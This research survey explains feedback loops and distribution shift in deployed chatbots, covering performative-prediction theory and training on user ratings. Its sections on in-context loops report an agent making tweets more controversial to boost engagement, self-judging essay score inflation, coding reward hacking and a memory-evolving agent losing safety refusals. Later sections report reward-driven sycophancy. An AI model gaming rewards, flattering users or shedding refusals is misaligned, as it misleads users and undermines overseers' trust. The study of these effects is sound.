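# Feedback loops and distribution shift in deployed language models: evidence from deployment and from simulation

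## What a feedback loop is, and what can shift

A deployed language model is one that people use through a product, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Users act on its answers, rate them, paste them into documents and web pages, and return with new questions. Some of that activity later becomes training data. A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs change the data that later shape the same model or its successor. A distribution shift is a change over time in how often different inputs, outputs or reactions occur. A feedback loop can cause a shift, but so can a school holiday or a software fault, so a shift alone is weak evidence of a loop.

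### The training and update cycle

Pretraining comes first. The developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the next word or word fragment well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later training steps for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on good responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness,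 safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

A candidate model then goes through automated tests, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks. Finally, the company runs a small A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. The released model runs with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each conversation and is normally hidden from users. An operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model's weights. Meanwhile, the company continues work on the next version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year.

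Data from deployment can enter this cycle at several points. Web pages that a model helped to write can end up in the next pretraining corpus. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) point out in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that developers often reuse real prompts for fine-tuning. Ratings can serve as a reward signal. A/B tests are easier to overlook because they don't change any weights, but users' reactions help decide which candidate is released.

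### What can shift

Five distributions can shift around a chatbot: who the users are, what they ask, what the model answers, how people react, and what text exists in the world. Machine learning has older terms for such shifts, which describe a task by its inputs X and their correct labels Y. *Drift Happens* (2026) gives the usual three definitions, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies them to large general-purpose models.

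- *Covariate shift*: the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X), the relation between an input and its label, stays put. When the school term starts, a chatbot gets more algebra questions, and the answers are the same as in July.
- *Label shift*: the overall mix of labels, P(Y), changes. Let Y record whether a request ought to meet with a refusal. After a widely reported poisoning, the share of such requests may double.
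- *Concept drift*: P(Y | X) itself changes, so that the same input calls for a different label. The right answer to a question about who is prime minister changes after an election. If Y is the user's rating, a reply full of emojis may please people one year and annoy them the next.

None of the three covers a change in the model's own answers, which can happen whenever the developer alters the weights, the system prompt or the software that runs the model. Such changes are usually measured with a behaviour rate, the number of times a defined behaviour occurs per 100,000 turns. This rate depends on both the model and its traffic. If P(x) is the share of turns of kind x, and r(x) is the rate of the behaviour on those turns, the overall rate is the sum of P(x) · r(x) over all kinds.

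Suppose a model flatters the user in 2,000 of every 100,000 turns in which people show it their own writing, and in 100 of every 100,000 other turns. If 5% of turns involve users' own writing, the overall rate is 195 per 100,000. If that share grows to 15%, the rate nearly doubles to 385, even though the model hasn't changed.

Real traffic does shift this much. Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. They compared sets of prompts with MAUVE, a measure on which a score near 0 means that two sets have little in common. The average score was 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places. They then fine-tuned small open models on prompts from one period, user group or place, and compared each with a model trained on data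 from the setting being tested. GPT-4o, acting as judge, ruled against the mismatched model in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the user groups differed. These percentages measure how often the mismatched model lost, not how much worse its answers were. Part of the gap may also reflect differences among the several OpenAI models that wrote the training answers in WildChat.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) classifies shifts by their origin. A shift is external if it would happen whatever software is in use, as when an ageing population changes a hospital's patients. It is internal if the deployed system causes it, as when a triage system alters when patients arrive. A deployed model's influence on the data collected later is called its performative effect, and it can make a prediction come true or prevent it from doing so. A forecast of death may lead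 doctors to withdraw treatment and so fulfil itself, while a forecast that a patient will be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Similarly, a chatbot that treats everyone as a beginner could drive experts away, leaving it with mostly beginners as users.

### The links of a loop

An internal shift is still only part of a loop. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow a distinction from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that turn input signals into output signals. In an open-loop system, signals run one way. In a closed-loop system, the output returns as an input to some earlier part. For a language model, the closed path has four links:

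1. Output: the model produces responses.
2. Effect: the responses change something outside the model, such as a rating, a habit or a web page.
3. Return path: the change gets back to the model or its developer.
4. Update: what comes back alters later outputs, through retraining or by some other means.

Every link must hold, and each must cause the next. One can check the first three by asking whether the returning data would have been different if the model had answered differently. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with lending. A bank that learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved has a feedback loop, because its decisions determine which records arrive. If records join the training set whatever the bank decides, there is no such loop, however often the bank retrains. When a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, the loop closes only if someone reuses the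 record of that default, for instance as training data.

Some common situations are harder to classify. Suppose an operator edits the system prompt and the chatbot becomes effusive. The answers change, and users may react, but if nothing the model wrote led to the edit, there is no feedback loop. If the operator made the edit because users had complained about earlier answers, there is a loop, in which the complaints are the return path and staff, rather than an algorithm, make the update by editing the prompt.

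A serving bug, a fault in the software that runs the model and delivers its answers, can garble responses while the weights stay the same. This cause is also outside any feedback loop, though the bug could start one if the developer later trains on the garbled conversations.

An influx of new users can be an external shift or part of a feedback loop, depending on why they came. If a television programme sent them, the shift is external. If the model's own answers attracted them, the effect link holds, but the loop is complete only if a later model answers differently because of their data. Pagan and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a speech recognition system loses users. Non-native speakers get poor service and leave, the remaining data come from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse.

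The most contentious case is a single round of training on user ratings. OpenAI did this in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Users rate the model's answers, the ratings enter training, and the new version answers differently. This completes one pass around the loop, but the ratings may mostly reflect a preference users already had, such as for agreement. In that case, ratings of a competitor's chatbot would have pushed the new version the same way. One pass also doesn't show that the process builds on itself, which would require users to rate the new version and those ratings to push the next one further.

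### Loops inside the context window

Retraining is one way to change a language model's outputs. The outputs also depend on the context window, the text the model processes before writing, which includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. When the consequences of earlier outputs enter that window, the next output changes immediately, without any change to the model's weights.

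*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies how feedback loops can cause harm while a model is in use. In-context reward hacking occurs when the model optimises an objective, possibly one that nobody spelled out, and creates harmful side effects in the process. In the paper's example, an agent (a model that acts through software) has the task of raising engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its previous tweets into the context window and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The paper examines how this kind of hacking arises through output-refinement, in which the model reworks what it has produced, and policy-refinement, in which it changes how it goes about the task.

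The tweet experiment contains all four links, but simulated users supplied the reactions. It therefore demonstrates a complete loop in simulation and does not show how strongly a real audience would reward controversy. Either way, a fixed set of test prompts never contains the consequences of the model's own answers, so a model can pass such a test and still misbehave once its outputs begin to affect its later inputs.

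In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024), a different team from Alexander Pan's in the tweet study, compared a model's scores for college application essays with those of human annotators. One model acted as both author and judge. The judge scored an essay and commented on it, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the history stayed close to the human scores, which suggests that the loop caused the gap, rather than a general weakness in the model's grading. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. GPT-4 showed less of the problem, and the team suggested that stronger models might be less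 prone to it.

Later results make that hope look doubtful, at least for code. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models programming problems with the expected results of two test cases swapped, so that a correct program would fail. The model saw one failed test per turn and could revise its program. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after several turns than at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from turn to turn when the tests were correct. Because the researchers planted the false feedback, the experiment measures how a loop carries an error forward, not how often such errors arise. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks raised the number of hacking errors in one 8-billion-parameter model from 229 to 855. Adding training examples with false feedback cut that number to 85.

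Some agents also keep a memory from task to task, so the loop continues beyond a single conversation. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent do three rounds of software repair and store strategies distilled from its own attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4% with the stored strategies in its context. In a separate test on sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the memories for that test themselves, so it doesn't show whether an agent's own work would produce such memories. The same mechanism can be useful. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts and corrections from its work and solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously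 failed.

Changes that build up in a context window come from a feedback loop only when the model's outputs affect its later inputs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Each side's arguments shaped the replies it received, so GPT-5's outputs could affect its later inputs. In the same paper, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political positions after reading texts from the opposing side. Grok 4's outputs had no effect on those texts, so this is drift from outside input. The term "in-context reward hacking" has also spread to behavior that doesn't require a loop. *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) applies it to models that exploit flaws in written instructions.

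### Kinds of evidence

Research on these loops draws on six kinds of evidence, and they bear on different links.

A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions. For example, Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that suitably constrained retraining settles down even under strong performative effects, provided that part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model. Whether a given chatbot meets that condition has to be measured. A simulation can run the whole loop hundreds of times and switch single links on and off, which no company would do to its customers. Its weak point is the effect link, because simulated users react as their designers or training made them react.

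Experiments with people test that link by randomly assigning participants to, say, a flattering or a neutral chatbot and comparing what they think or do afterwards. These experiments are usually short, and nothing from them feeds back into a model.

Replaying real conversations is a way to study the output link. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take the opening of a past conversation and have an unreleased model write the next response. Because the openings come from real conversations, the method is good for estimating how often a behaviour occurs. But the users were talking to an older model, so the method does not show how they would have replied to the new one.

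Only observation of a deployment can provide evidence in which every link is real at once, but that evidence is the hardest to interpret, because a new version typically changes several things together while the traffic also changes for other reasons. Randomised experiments in a deployment deal with much of this by giving two versions to comparable users over the same weeks. However, the versions can influence each other if they train on shared data, which matters a great deal for feedback loops. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses this problem for recommendation systems. It cites a field experiment in which a platform showed one group more recent content. The platform had not altered the control group's algorithm, but that group began to consume more recent content too, because both algorithms trained on the same pool of data. In the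 paper's mathematical model, such sharing can even make the worse algorithm appear better. An algorithm that never tries anything new does badly alone, but in a shared pool it benefits from the other algorithm's discoveries without the losses that come from trying new things.

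## When repeated retraining settles and when it runs away

When a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced, successive versions may differ less and less, or each may go further than the last. The theory of performative prediction addresses when each happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out its framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020) with loans and traffic forecasts in mind, so most of the results concern models that predict a number. Applying them to a model that writes text requires further assumptions, some of them doubtful.

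### Stable and optimal models

The framework uses a distribution map, D, which takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that the developer collects after deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes D(θ) is the same for every model. A loss function measures how badly a model's predictions fit the data. In repeated risk minimisation, an idealised form of retraining, the developer deploys a model θ(t), collects data from D(θ(t)), finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploys them as θ(t+1).

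A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it induces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts that the coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the performative effect.

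With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X is +1, this stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and heads come up 75% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model, at μ/(1 − 2ε) or about 0.33, has a slightly lower error of 0.183, although when X is +1 it forecasts an 83% chance of heads and heads come up only 77% of the time. Its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

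The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which shares its main title with the original paper, distinguishes two ways of lowering the loss, learning and steering. Learning fits the model to current conditions, and steering changes those conditions to make prediction easier.

A developer can test for stability by retraining on current data and checking whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to certify because it depends on the data that every other model would have produced, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the model, even if a better one exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when performative effects are weak and the loss is well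 behaved, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general they can be far apart. A chatbot would be stable if retraining on new user ratings left it unchanged, which could be true of a flattering chatbot as well as an honest one.

### The classical condition for convergence

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues involves three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity: the furthest the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit.
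- β, the smoothness: how much a change in a data point can alter the slope of the loss.
- γ, the strong convexity: how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, which means the data must respond weakly to the model compared with how strongly a given set of data determines the best model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the initial distance.

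Without these assumptions, retraining can cycle without settling. Suppose the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 when it is lower. A developer who forecasts 1 observes 0, retrains to forecast 0, observes 1, and so on for ever. There is no stable point because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 1/2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, some published forecast will come true despite influencing the outcome.

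Jumps are common in practice. A doctor who treats every patient above a certain predicted risk creates a jump at that threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". Without that assumption, a stable model may not exist, and finding one that does can be as hard as problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. They propose randomising among several models. In the example above, the developer could toss a fair coin to choose between a forecast of 0.5 and one of 0.499. The pooled outcomes are then half zeros and half ones, and no single forecast fits them appreciably better than the mixture does.

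Such a mixture always exists, and for convex losses Farina and Perdomo show how to find one after a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. The result is useful for a model with twenty parameters, but it offers no practical guarantee for a language model, which has billions of parameters and a loss that isn't convex.

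### A recursion for strong feedback

Hardt obtains convergence under strong feedback by assuming more about how outcomes respond to the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the quality of the video and partly on the prediction itself, because the platform gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. If the platform deploys the predictor f(t), the average outcome for each video is

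a f* + b f(t)

Here f* is the stable signal (quality, in this case), a is its strength, and b is the strength of the feedback. The developer retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty of d times the square of the prediction. This regularisation pulls predictions towards zero.

The next predictor follows from a short calculation. For a single video, let m be the average outcome and u the new prediction. Apart from a constant, the developer minimises (u − m)² + d u². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(u − m) + 2du = 0, so u = m/(1 + d). Substituting the average outcome for m gives the recursion:

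f(t+1) = [a f* + b f(t)] / (1 + d)

At a fixed point, f(t+1) equals f(t), which gives f = a f* / (1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the distance to this point by b/(1 + d). Retraining therefore converges from any starting point if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. If b is outside that range, the predictions move further away with each round. Changes in which videos people see don't affect the calculation, as long as every kind of video still appears in the data.

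The table follows one video with f* = 1 and a = 0.2, starting from a prediction of 0.

| Feedback b | Penalty d | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.542 | 1.303 | settles at 2 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.662 | 3.187 | grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.284 | 0.394 | 0.812 | settles at 1 |

With b = 0.9 the process settles, but at ten times the value that the signal alone would produce, so a loop can converge and still have a large effect. The first two rows look much alike for the first few rounds, although only one settles, so a rising series of measurements is weak evidence of a runaway loop.

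Feedback can also be negative, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be empty. With b = −0.5 and no penalty, the values run 0.2, 0.1, 0.15, 0.125 and converge to about 0.133, alternating above and below it.

The third row of the table shows that a penalty can keep feedback from running away. The penalised predictions have the wrong scale but remain proportional to f*, so they rank the videos by quality. When only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictor to a fixed size after every round. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking however strong the positive feedback is, unless the starting predictor is the exact opposite of the signal. The recovery is slower when the feedback is stronger.

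### Measuring the feedback from successive versions

If the recursion holds, a developer can calculate b from three successive versions. Subtracting one round from the next cancels the stable signal, so each change is b/(1 + d) times the previous change. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.18 from round 1 to round 2 and by 0.162 from round 2 to round 3. The ratio 0.162/0.18 is 0.9, which equals b because d is 0. With a penalty, the developer multiplies the ratio by 1 + d to get b. The stable signal is then 0.38 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the stable point is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The developer could move straight to that point without dozens more rounds.

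The method breaks down when the world changes between updates. Suppose the signal's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.25 just before round 3. The prediction then becomes 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.592, the last change is 0.212, and the ratio is 1.18. The developer would conclude that the loop is running away, although the true feedback strength is still 0.9. The method can also detect feedback where there is none. If b is 0 and the signal climbs from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4, successive changes are equal and the calculation gives b = 1. Hardt shows that under such changes the ratio isolates the feedback only if one knows something about how the signal and the feedback strength change.

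Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model retraining when both kinds of change happen at once. A share α of the data comes from an outside source that the deployed model can't influence, and the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. The outside data dilute the feedback, so the factor by which each round shrinks the distance falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. A loop with a factor of 1.5 isn't guaranteed to settle, but if half the data come from outside, the factor falls to 0.75, which is below 1.

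However, the stable point now moves whenever the outside source changes, so retraining has to track it. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the accumulated excess loss grows with how far the stable point moves in total. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when the outside world drifts slowly, and may do badly when it fluctuates.

### Early experiments with model-labelled data

Taori and Hashimoto (2023) had already examined a simpler feedback loop in *Data Feedback Loops*, where a model labels new examples and its labels join the next training set. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They remain useful because they compare a theoretical bound with the behavior of neural networks that the researchers actually retrained.

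In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. How far the mix of labels can drift depends on how faithfully a trained model reproduces the mix in its training data. For example, suppose two-thirds of a set of photographs of health workers are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A classifier that always picks the more likely label will call everyone a nurse. If its labels then make up half the data, the share labelled "nurse" rises to 83%. A model that chooses labels at random in the proportions of its training data leaves the share at two-thirds.

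Let δ be the largest gap between the bias of the training data and the bias of the resulting model. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias never departs from that of the human labels by more than

δ (m + k) / m

This bound has the same form as Hardt's fixed point, and it holds as long as people keep supplying some of the labels and the model stays faithful. In the long run, a share k/(m + k) of the data carries the model's bias back into training, and each retraining adds up to δ. The total bias is therefore at most δ divided by 1 − k/(m + k). If the model labels 80% of new examples, the original error can grow up to fivefold.

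The first experiment used small images, half of them dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of images that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of new examples, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy also improved, because the training set kept growing.

The second used photographs of people doing activities such as cooking. For activities with a female majority in the data, 70% of the labels were female, but the first model already predicted female 90% of the time. With a δ of 20 points, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. After 16 rounds, the female share had reached 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. The male share also rose for activities with a male majority.

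In the third experiment, GPT-2 small completed sentences from a collection that included toxic text, and the model wrote 80% of the new completions. When it sampled words at random from the likelier options, the proportion of toxic completions stayed at 14.5%. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words, the proportion fell to 11.5%, further below the 23% in the human text, so feedback amplified the model's initial error. Beam search also produced repetitive text full of quotation marks. Their average number per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.1 in the human text. That rise exceeded the theorem's bound for the number of rounds completed. The theorem's main condition had failed because beam search doesn't reproduce the model's training distribution. Deliberately overfitting the model to its training data brought the average down to 0.8, but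 the completions became less coherent and copied more of the training text.

Taori and Hashimoto assumed that human labeling stays the same over time and that every model output enters the training pool. They point out that people actually choose which outputs to post. The model in their set-up also doesn't influence what people write or want, so the experiments cover only the feedback from outputs re-entering the training data and leave out any performative effect on users.

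### How well the assumptions fit a chatbot

Hardt's basic recursion follows one target with one feedback strength. ChatGPT's training has many reward signals, and the behaviours they reward can affect one another. Suppose flattery and length each have a feedback strength of 0.6, which would be safe on its own. If each also feeds the other with a strength of 0.5, a rise in both is multiplied by 1.1 every round and runs away. Hardt's general version covers such cases by replacing the single feedback strength, b, with a matrix, but a developer would then have to measure every entry.

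Unequal feedback can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the stable signal contributes 0.2 to the score for frank criticism and 0.1 to the score for praise. If the feedback strength is 0.5 for criticism and 0.9 for praise, and there is no penalty, criticism settles at 0.4 and praise at 1. Hardt's conclusion that retraining eventually ranks things by the stable signal therefore depends on feedback being roughly equal for all of them. Nothing suggests that feedback is roughly equal for the things people like in a chatbot.

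The assumption of an additive response is less restrictive than it looks. If the outcome is a click or a thumbs-up, whose probability follows an S-shaped curve, Hardt recovers the same recursion with a suitable loss function. But users can only rate answers that the model produces, so the amount of feedback on a type of answer depends on how often the model produces it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) include this dependence in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their setup, a generative model offers several candidates, a user picks one, and the next version trains on the picks. Retraining multiplies the frequency of each type of output by a factor that reflects how well that type does against the others.

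Suppose users choose between two candidate answers and prefer the flattering one 60% of the time when only one of them is flattering. Let p be the current share of flattering answers. Both candidates are flattering with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), so the next share is p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p). Starting from 0.5, the share rises to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 over the next three rounds and eventually approaches 1, whereas the additive recursion would have kept both types in some fixed proportion.

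Wei and colleagues also let users' preferences drift towards what the model shows them. When training uses only the users' picks, any distinct type of output can then become the final winner if it has a large enough head start. In Hardt's recursion, by contrast, the starting point stops mattering once the process converges. In Wei and colleagues' setup, mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source restores a single end point that doesn't depend on the start. Hardt reaches a similar conclusion for language models that train on a mixture of human and model text. Wei and colleagues' experiments with image generators and GPT-2 matched their theory, but they calculated the drift in users' preferences from their equations rather than observing it in people.

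The theory also assumes known rounds, in which a developer deploys one version, collects its data, retrains fully and repeats. But a company may have several versions in use at once, keep data from older ones, and edit the system prompt between updates. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the classical distribution map also has no memory. It treats the environment as reacting to each model as if it were the first, whereas people who have used a chatbot for a year don't start afresh with each release. Some extensions of the theory allow for memory, but they need assumptions about how quickly people adjust. Timing also limits the two-step method. At the pace of GPT-4o's first year, which had five major updates, three successive versions span about five months, and the world is likely to change in that time.

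Nobody has measured the feedback strength b for a deployed chatbot, whether the feedback returns through ratings, prompts or published text. The strength of the stable signal is also unknown. This is how much of what users reward would stay the same whatever model they had been using. Companies know which penalties and competing reward signals they apply in training, but no published estimate puts these on the same scale as b, so we can't tell whether b is above or below 1 + d in a real system. There is also no public figure for the share of a chatbot's new training data that its earlier versions influenced.

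For other products, researchers have at least measured how a system's output changes what users do. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on a study of search advertising which found that moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, about 21% of the second slot's rate. This effect is easier to measure than a chatbot's because slots are few and discrete, and a click follows within seconds. A chatbot's influence may take months to show, and it has no single outcome like a click.

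Logs of past use can reveal performative effects under some conditions. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, one is that the system's predictions contained suitable randomness, since otherwise the effect of a prediction is hard to separate from the effect of the circumstances that led to it. Chatbots usually sample their words at random, so a company could compare how people react to different answers to the same question. That would measure the response to a single answer, but b in the recursion describes how a whole population's data change after months with a new version. Estimating b would require keeping comparable groups of users on different versions for that long, with separate training data for each group.

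## User ratings as a training reward

Ratings are the most direct way for a chatbot's users to affect its weights. A click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback. Developers can also infer implicit feedback from a user's next message, in which the user may thank the model, correct it or rephrase the question. Both can serve as a reward signal.

### From a reaction to a reward

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of the process. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. They did this in four steps:

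1. *Choose a signal.* New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The correlation was stronger than for thumbs-up, so the team chose hearts.
2. *Label responses.* The team collected a million responses with the conversations that led up to them, and labelled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. Silence therefore counts as a negative, although users leave about 999 in 1,000 messages without a heart. The team oversampled the rare positives until they made up 10% of the data.
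3. *Train a reward model.* A small language model learned to estimate p, the probability that a response will receive a heart. Training minimises −log p for responses with a heart and −log(1 − p) for the others. The finished model can score responses that no user has ever seen.
4. *Train the chatbot.* For each prompt the chatbot wrote four responses, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions to compare.

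Implicit feedback needs an extra step, because a person or model must first decide whether a message contains feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts users' messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting the error, and asking for missing information. It uses GPT-4o-mini to do the sorting at scale. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, 61% of the messages the model flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback, so a reward built on its labels would include those mistakes.

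The last training step can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, but when the highest-scoring of every four answers is selected, 30% of the selected answers are flattering. Training on the selected answers moves the model's share of flattering answers from 20% towards 30%, even though most of the selected answers aren't flattering, and further training can raise the share again.

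Meta then gave the three versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 9.7% rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%. The gains were largest for role-play, relationship support and companionship.

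Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores also fell, although the paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety held up. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one when they finish a conversation. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone typing gibberish.

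Because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, this is good evidence that training on user reactions caused the change. The trial covers all four links of a feedback loop once, with real users at both ends. Han and colleagues don't report training another version on the new hearts, so we don't know whether a further round would have made the farewells even more common. Each training run took one or two days. The coding tool Cursor, which also trains on live use, has gone through the cycle faster.

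### Who rates, what they can judge, and when

The people who react are a small and unusual sample. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The sample also changes over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users may submit fewer complaints about them, so emotional conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. Ratings can therefore change even when users' preferences stay the same.

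How much raters like agreement also depends on who they are and what task they are given. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of people's choices between answers. They calculated a margin: how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's crowdworkers and 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

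The datasets differed most when agreeing with the user would do harm. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So people don't always reward flattery. But choosing between two answers is a different task from rating one with a thumbs up or down in the middle of a conversation, when the user has no other answer to compare it with.

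Raters can judge only what they can see and check. Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, presumably because the people giving hearts often couldn't tell the difference either. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

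Some consequences of a conversation appear only after the user has rated it. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by validating a persecution story or scripting a message to a partner. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when the transcript showed that the user had gone on to act against their own values, often with signs of regret. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, which is consistent with their not having noticed that it was false. Since each rating covers a whole conversation, the data can't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

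A reward model doesn't always reproduce this tilt in raw ratings. In the same paper, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, then selected the answer that a preference model scored highest. A preference model is a reward model trained on choices between answers, and Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the mixed reward had weakened the users' tilt without correcting it.

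### A warning from simulated users in 2024

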